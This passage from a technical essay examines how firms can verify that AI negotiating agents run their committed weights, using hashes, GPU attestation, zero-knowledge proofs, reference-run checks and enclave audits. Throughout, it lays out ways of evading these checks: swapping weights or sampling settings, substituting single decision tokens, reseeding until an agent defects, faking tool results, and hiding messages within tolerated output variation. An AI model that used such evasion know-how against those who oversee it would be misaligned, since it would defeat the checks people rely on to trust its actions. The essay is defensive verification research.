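The simplest way to cheat is to show one set of weights and run another. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, lists substitutions that save money for a company selling access to a language model, such as using a smaller model, storing the weights less precisely, skipping layers or reusing an old answer. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) also considers companies that substitute another model for only some requests, which is harder to notice. A negotiating agent's owner could likewise run different weights only in the largest deals.

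The owner might also update the weights after the inspection. Even an honest update can change how the agent treats its partners, so they can no longer rely on the earlier inspection.

Finally, the owner can change the agent's behavior without touching its weights. Suppose the counterpart has just cooperated, so network A should receive x = 1 and cooperate:

| What the owner changes | What happens | Action |
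|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A scores cooperation at 1 and defection at 0, and takes the higher score | Cooperates |
| Memory | A receives a false record, x = 0 | Defects |
| Sampling settings | A chooses at random, with the odds set by the scores | Defects 27% of the time |
| Human control | A chooses to cooperate, but a person replaces its choice | Defects |

The third row uses the usual sampling rule for language models, which makes each option's probability proportional to e^(score/temperature). At a temperature of 1, A cooperates with probability e/(e + 1), or 73%. A language model's behavior also depends on its system prompt (the standing instructions its owner gives it) and on the results of any tools it uses.

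### Committing to a file

SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit string. Changing a single weight gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one. A firm that publishes the hash of its weights therefore can't later present other weights as the originals. Hashing takes very little computation, even for the largest models, and the partner can check the hash without trusting anyone.

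If both firms publish hashes before either reveals its weights, neither can design its agent in response to the other's. Each firm should add a long random number to its file before hashing it. Without this number, the other firm could hash public models and look for a match.

The firm can include more than weights in the file. Song's system commits to the weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule together. Any update to these requires a new hash, so the partner knows that the old reading may no longer apply.

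But a hash proves only which file the firm committed to. The firm could publish the hash of a cooperative network, disclose that network and run a different one. The partner needs further evidence that the committed file produces the agent's actions.

### Attestation by the hardware

Some processors can run software in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, whose memory the machine's operator can't read or alter. The processor can also sign a report of the software it loaded, called an attestation. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes how this works on NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs), and *Attestable Audit* (2026) adds a step that covers the weights:

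1. Each GPU comes with its own secret key built into the hardware, and a certificate for that key.
2. When the GPU starts, it combines the secret with measurements of its firmware to produce a second key, which signs its reports.
3. The partner checks the signature against a chain of certificates that leads back to the manufacturer. Separate measurements identify the software that runs the model.
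4. That software calculates the hash of the weights it loads and includes it in the evidence. The partner compares this with the hash that the firm published.

A valid attestation shows that a genuine chip started known software, which loaded the committed weights. As *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains, the signed measurement covers the software loaded at launch. The partner therefore has to read the software's source code to check that it can't switch weights later. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) extends the attestation to the system prompt and private inputs, with a signed statement that ties them and the weights to the output.

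Attestation slows models only slightly, even large ones. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports a slowdown of under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and close to zero for one with 70 billion.

The main drawback is the trust it requires. Song points out that the partner relies on the chip maker's root keys and firmware, and on the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from measurements such as timing or power use. A firm that runs its agent on its own machines also has physical access to the chip. A neutral cloud company would be a safer host, but both firms would then have to trust that company too.

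### Proving the computation

A cryptographic proof can show that the committed weights produce a given output from a given input, without requiring trust in a chip maker. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing the weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes how the prover commits to the weights and every intermediate value, then shows that these values satisfy the network's equations. Many of the equations involve very long sums, and a method called sumcheck lets the partner verify them without adding up all the terms.

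Suppose the prover has committed to the numbers 2, 5, 1 and 4 and claims that they total 12. The numbers can be arranged in a grid, with 2 and 5 in row 0 and 1 and 4 in row 1. Extending the rows and columns linearly gives values for other rows and columns.

1. The prover gives a formula for the total of row x, which is 7 − 2x. The partner checks that rows 0 and 1 add up to 12.
2. The partner picks a random row, say row 10, where the formula gives −13.
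3. The prover gives a formula for the entry in column y of that row, −8 + 3y. The partner checks that columns 0 and 1 add up to −13.
4. The partner picks a random column, say column 4, where the formula gives 4. The prover opens the commitment to show that the value at row 10, column 4 really is 4.

If the true total isn't 12, the prover has to give a false formula in step 1. Two different straight lines cross at most once, and real systems choose the random row from an enormous set of numbers, so the false formula almost certainly gives the wrong total for that row. The prover then needs another false formula in step 3, which step 4 will almost certainly expose. Doubling the number of terms adds only one round, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds.

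Producing these proofs used to be practical only for fairly small language models. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which works on a model with 401 billion weights. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes another new system and compares the two. The figures for zkLLM, from 2024, come from Xia and colleagues:

| System | Weights in the model | Time to prove | Size of proof | Hides the weights |
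|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | Under 0.2 MB | Yes |
| FlashProve | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 220 seconds for 24 texts of 1,024 tokens | 18.8 MB | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | No |

A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. Song reports that FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long as an efficient server needs to process the same text. This overhead is too high for every chatbot reply, but not for a large deal. Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents.

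Each of Sable's proofs reveals a little about the weights, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal them completely. This doesn't matter if the partner already has the weights, but it does if a firm wants to keep them secret.

The proofs in both new systems cover an integer version of the model, because floating-point arithmetic can give slightly different results from one run to the next. The integer version is a slightly different agent. In one of Solberg's tests, its most likely next token matched the original's at only 86.3% of positions. A partner that relies on these proofs should therefore read the integer version's weights, and the firm has to use that version in the negotiation.

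The partner also has to check how much of a reply the proof covers. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token, and FlashProve doesn't check random sampling. Sable covers every token, the random choices, and the point where the reply stops. The random numbers must come from a seed that the firm didn't choose. Otherwise, the firm could keep running network A at temperature 1 until it defected, which would take fewer than four tries on average, and then submit a valid proof of that run.

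Checking only part of the computation takes less work. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) uses proofs of sampled layers and includes one run on a model with 70 billion weights. Song's system keeps the original floating-point arithmetic and proves random samples of the computation and the generated tokens. But with its default settings, a firm could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Song chose these settings to catch firms that save money by running a cheaper model, which usually affects most of the computation.

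Defecting may require changing only one token, such as "accept" or "decline". If the partner checks 105 randomly chosen tokens out of 1,000, it misses a single substituted token about 90% of the time. The firms should therefore agree which tokens express the decision, and prove all the computation that produced them.

Even a complete proof doesn't show that the inputs were true. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) warn that a dishonest provider can invent the results of an agent's tools to steer what the agent does next, and that earlier proof systems cover only the language model's computation.

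### Comparing outputs with a reference run

A partner that has the weights can also run the network on the same input and compare its output with the agent's. For networks as small as Crayton's, the two should match exactly. Large language models are harder to reproduce because small rounding differences can change a token, and each changed token affects those that follow. *DiFR* (2025) cites an experiment in which a model with 235 billion weights received the same input 1,000 times and produced 80 different outputs, even though it always chose the most likely token.

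*DiFR* gives the provider and the checker the same random seed and measures how far the output departs from the reference run. An honest provider then has almost no freedom in what it generates, so a large departure suggests different weights or settings. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) instead compares compact summaries of the model's activations.

Each check takes only about as much computation as running the model again, and the partner can choose which outputs to check. But the checks give statistical evidence, not proof. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) tested a seed-based check on a model with 30 billion weights, with a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. A dishonest server could still use up to 0.5% of its output's information capacity to carry a hidden message. That limit is useful against smuggling out a huge file of weights, but it is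 less reassuring in a negotiation, where rounding differences could be a plausible excuse for a defection if the model scores "accept" and "decline" almost equally.

The checker needs the weights, the complete input and the seed. If the partner isn't allowed to see these, someone it trusts has to run the check. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes recording a data center's network traffic, committing to the records and checking a random sample of them in an isolated environment. The checks could cover the software around a model as well as the model.

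Without the weights, a partner can only look for statistical signs of substitution in the text. *API-TAIL* (2026) tested one such method, which had a false-alarm rate of at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest services. When a service replaced 10% of its responses, the method detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. But the method needs many responses, and a single large deal may provide only a few.

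Changes in settings are even harder to detect from text. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), an audit flagged a different base model 78% of the time but a small change in temperature only 8% of the time. The audit was deliberately designed to ignore temperature because its purpose was to catch substituted models. But a partner worried about defection can't ignore temperature, as the example with network A shows.

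### Inspecting weights without revealing them

A firm may not want to disclose its agent's weights, especially if the disclosure is one-sided, because the other firm could copy the agent or search for ways to exploit it.

The firms could give their weights to an auditor who runs the reader on both agents and announces only the verdicts. Both firms would then have to trust the auditor to keep the weights safe and report honestly.

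*Attestable Audits* (2025) replaces most of this trust with an enclave. The enclave creates an encryption key, which the developer uses to upload the model. The auditor uploads the test program. The enclave runs the program on the model and publishes a signed result tied to the hashes of the model and the program. Once the model is in use, further attestations link each response to the audited model. For conditional cooperation, the test program would be the reader.

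A dishonest test program could leak some of the weights by copying them into a long report, so the enclave should release only "accept" or "reject". *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes it as unclear how well audits of this kind prevent auditors from extracting weights.

An enclave can also keep the reader secret, which makes it harder to design an agent that fools it. But a firm could still learn from the verdicts if it were allowed to submit many agents. Suppose the reader misses 6% of defectors and its errors are independent. A firm that submits 20 different defectors then has a 71% chance of getting at least one accepted. The firms should allow only one or very few submissions per deal.

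A developer can also prove a single property of its model's weights while keeping them hidden. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which the developer commits to a model, privately computes any agreed function of it, and publishes the result with a zero-knowledge proof. The model's architecture remains visible. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) describes a similar way to prove benchmark scores and then check that the model in use has the same hash as the one tested.

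*zkLLMPoT* (2026) presents a method for proving that a committed model reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by an auditor. Such a score has the same weakness as any black-box test. For a model with 13 billion weights and a 512-token input, the operations the method covers take about 131 seconds to prove.

The agreed function could instead check a certificate about the network's behavior or run a reader on the weights. A language model would be a practical reader only for small networks. One of Crayton's networks has 1,218 weights, which would take about 3,200 tokens in Kundu's format. That is within Sable's range, but a firm would need a prover that hides the weights.

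### One exchange, from commitment to play

Suppose a buyer and a supplier want their agents to negotiate a contract. Each agent can cooperate by reporting its firm's real costs and needs, or defect by misstating them.

1. The firms agree on a reader, on what counts as cooperation and on which parts of each agent the checks will cover. Either firm can later change anything they leave out, such as a memory file or a search tool.
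2. Each firm publishes a hash of its agent's weights, system prompt, starting memory, list of tools and sampling settings. It also commits to a secret random number. Nothing yet shows that either firm will run the agent it has committed to.
3. Both firms upload their encrypted agents to an enclave run by a neutral cloud company. The enclave compares the agents with the published hashes and runs the reader on each. A dishonest firm can still get through if its agent fools the reader, or if it has found a flaw in the enclave.
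4. The enclave releases both verdicts together, and the firms continue only if both are favorable. If a firm updates its agent at this point, the hash changes and the enclave has to inspect the agent again.
5. The firms reveal their random numbers and combine them into a seed that neither could choose alone. Each agent then negotiates inside an enclave that attests to the committed files, or attaches a proof to every message. Substituting other weights would now require breaking the attestation or the proof. But the supplier could put false costs into the database that its agent consults, and its honest agent would pass them on.
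6. An escrow service, which holds the contract until both sides meet its conditions, makes it binding only if every message has valid evidence that matches the hashes. This matters because a proof that arrives after the goods have changed hands is too late to prevent a betrayal. A manager could still stop the agent before its last message, or sign the contract and then fail to deliver.

The last two gaps remain even if every reading and proof is correct. To guard against false costs, an accountant could sign the supplier's figures before the agent sees them, so that the partner trusts the accountant instead of the supplier. To discourage failure to deliver, each firm could pay a deposit that it loses if it breaks the contract. With the usual payoffs, a deposit worth more than 2 would outweigh the gain from defecting against a cooperator. Deposits work only if someone can establish which firm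 broke the contract, and firms that could establish this for every kind of defection would not need to read each other's weights.
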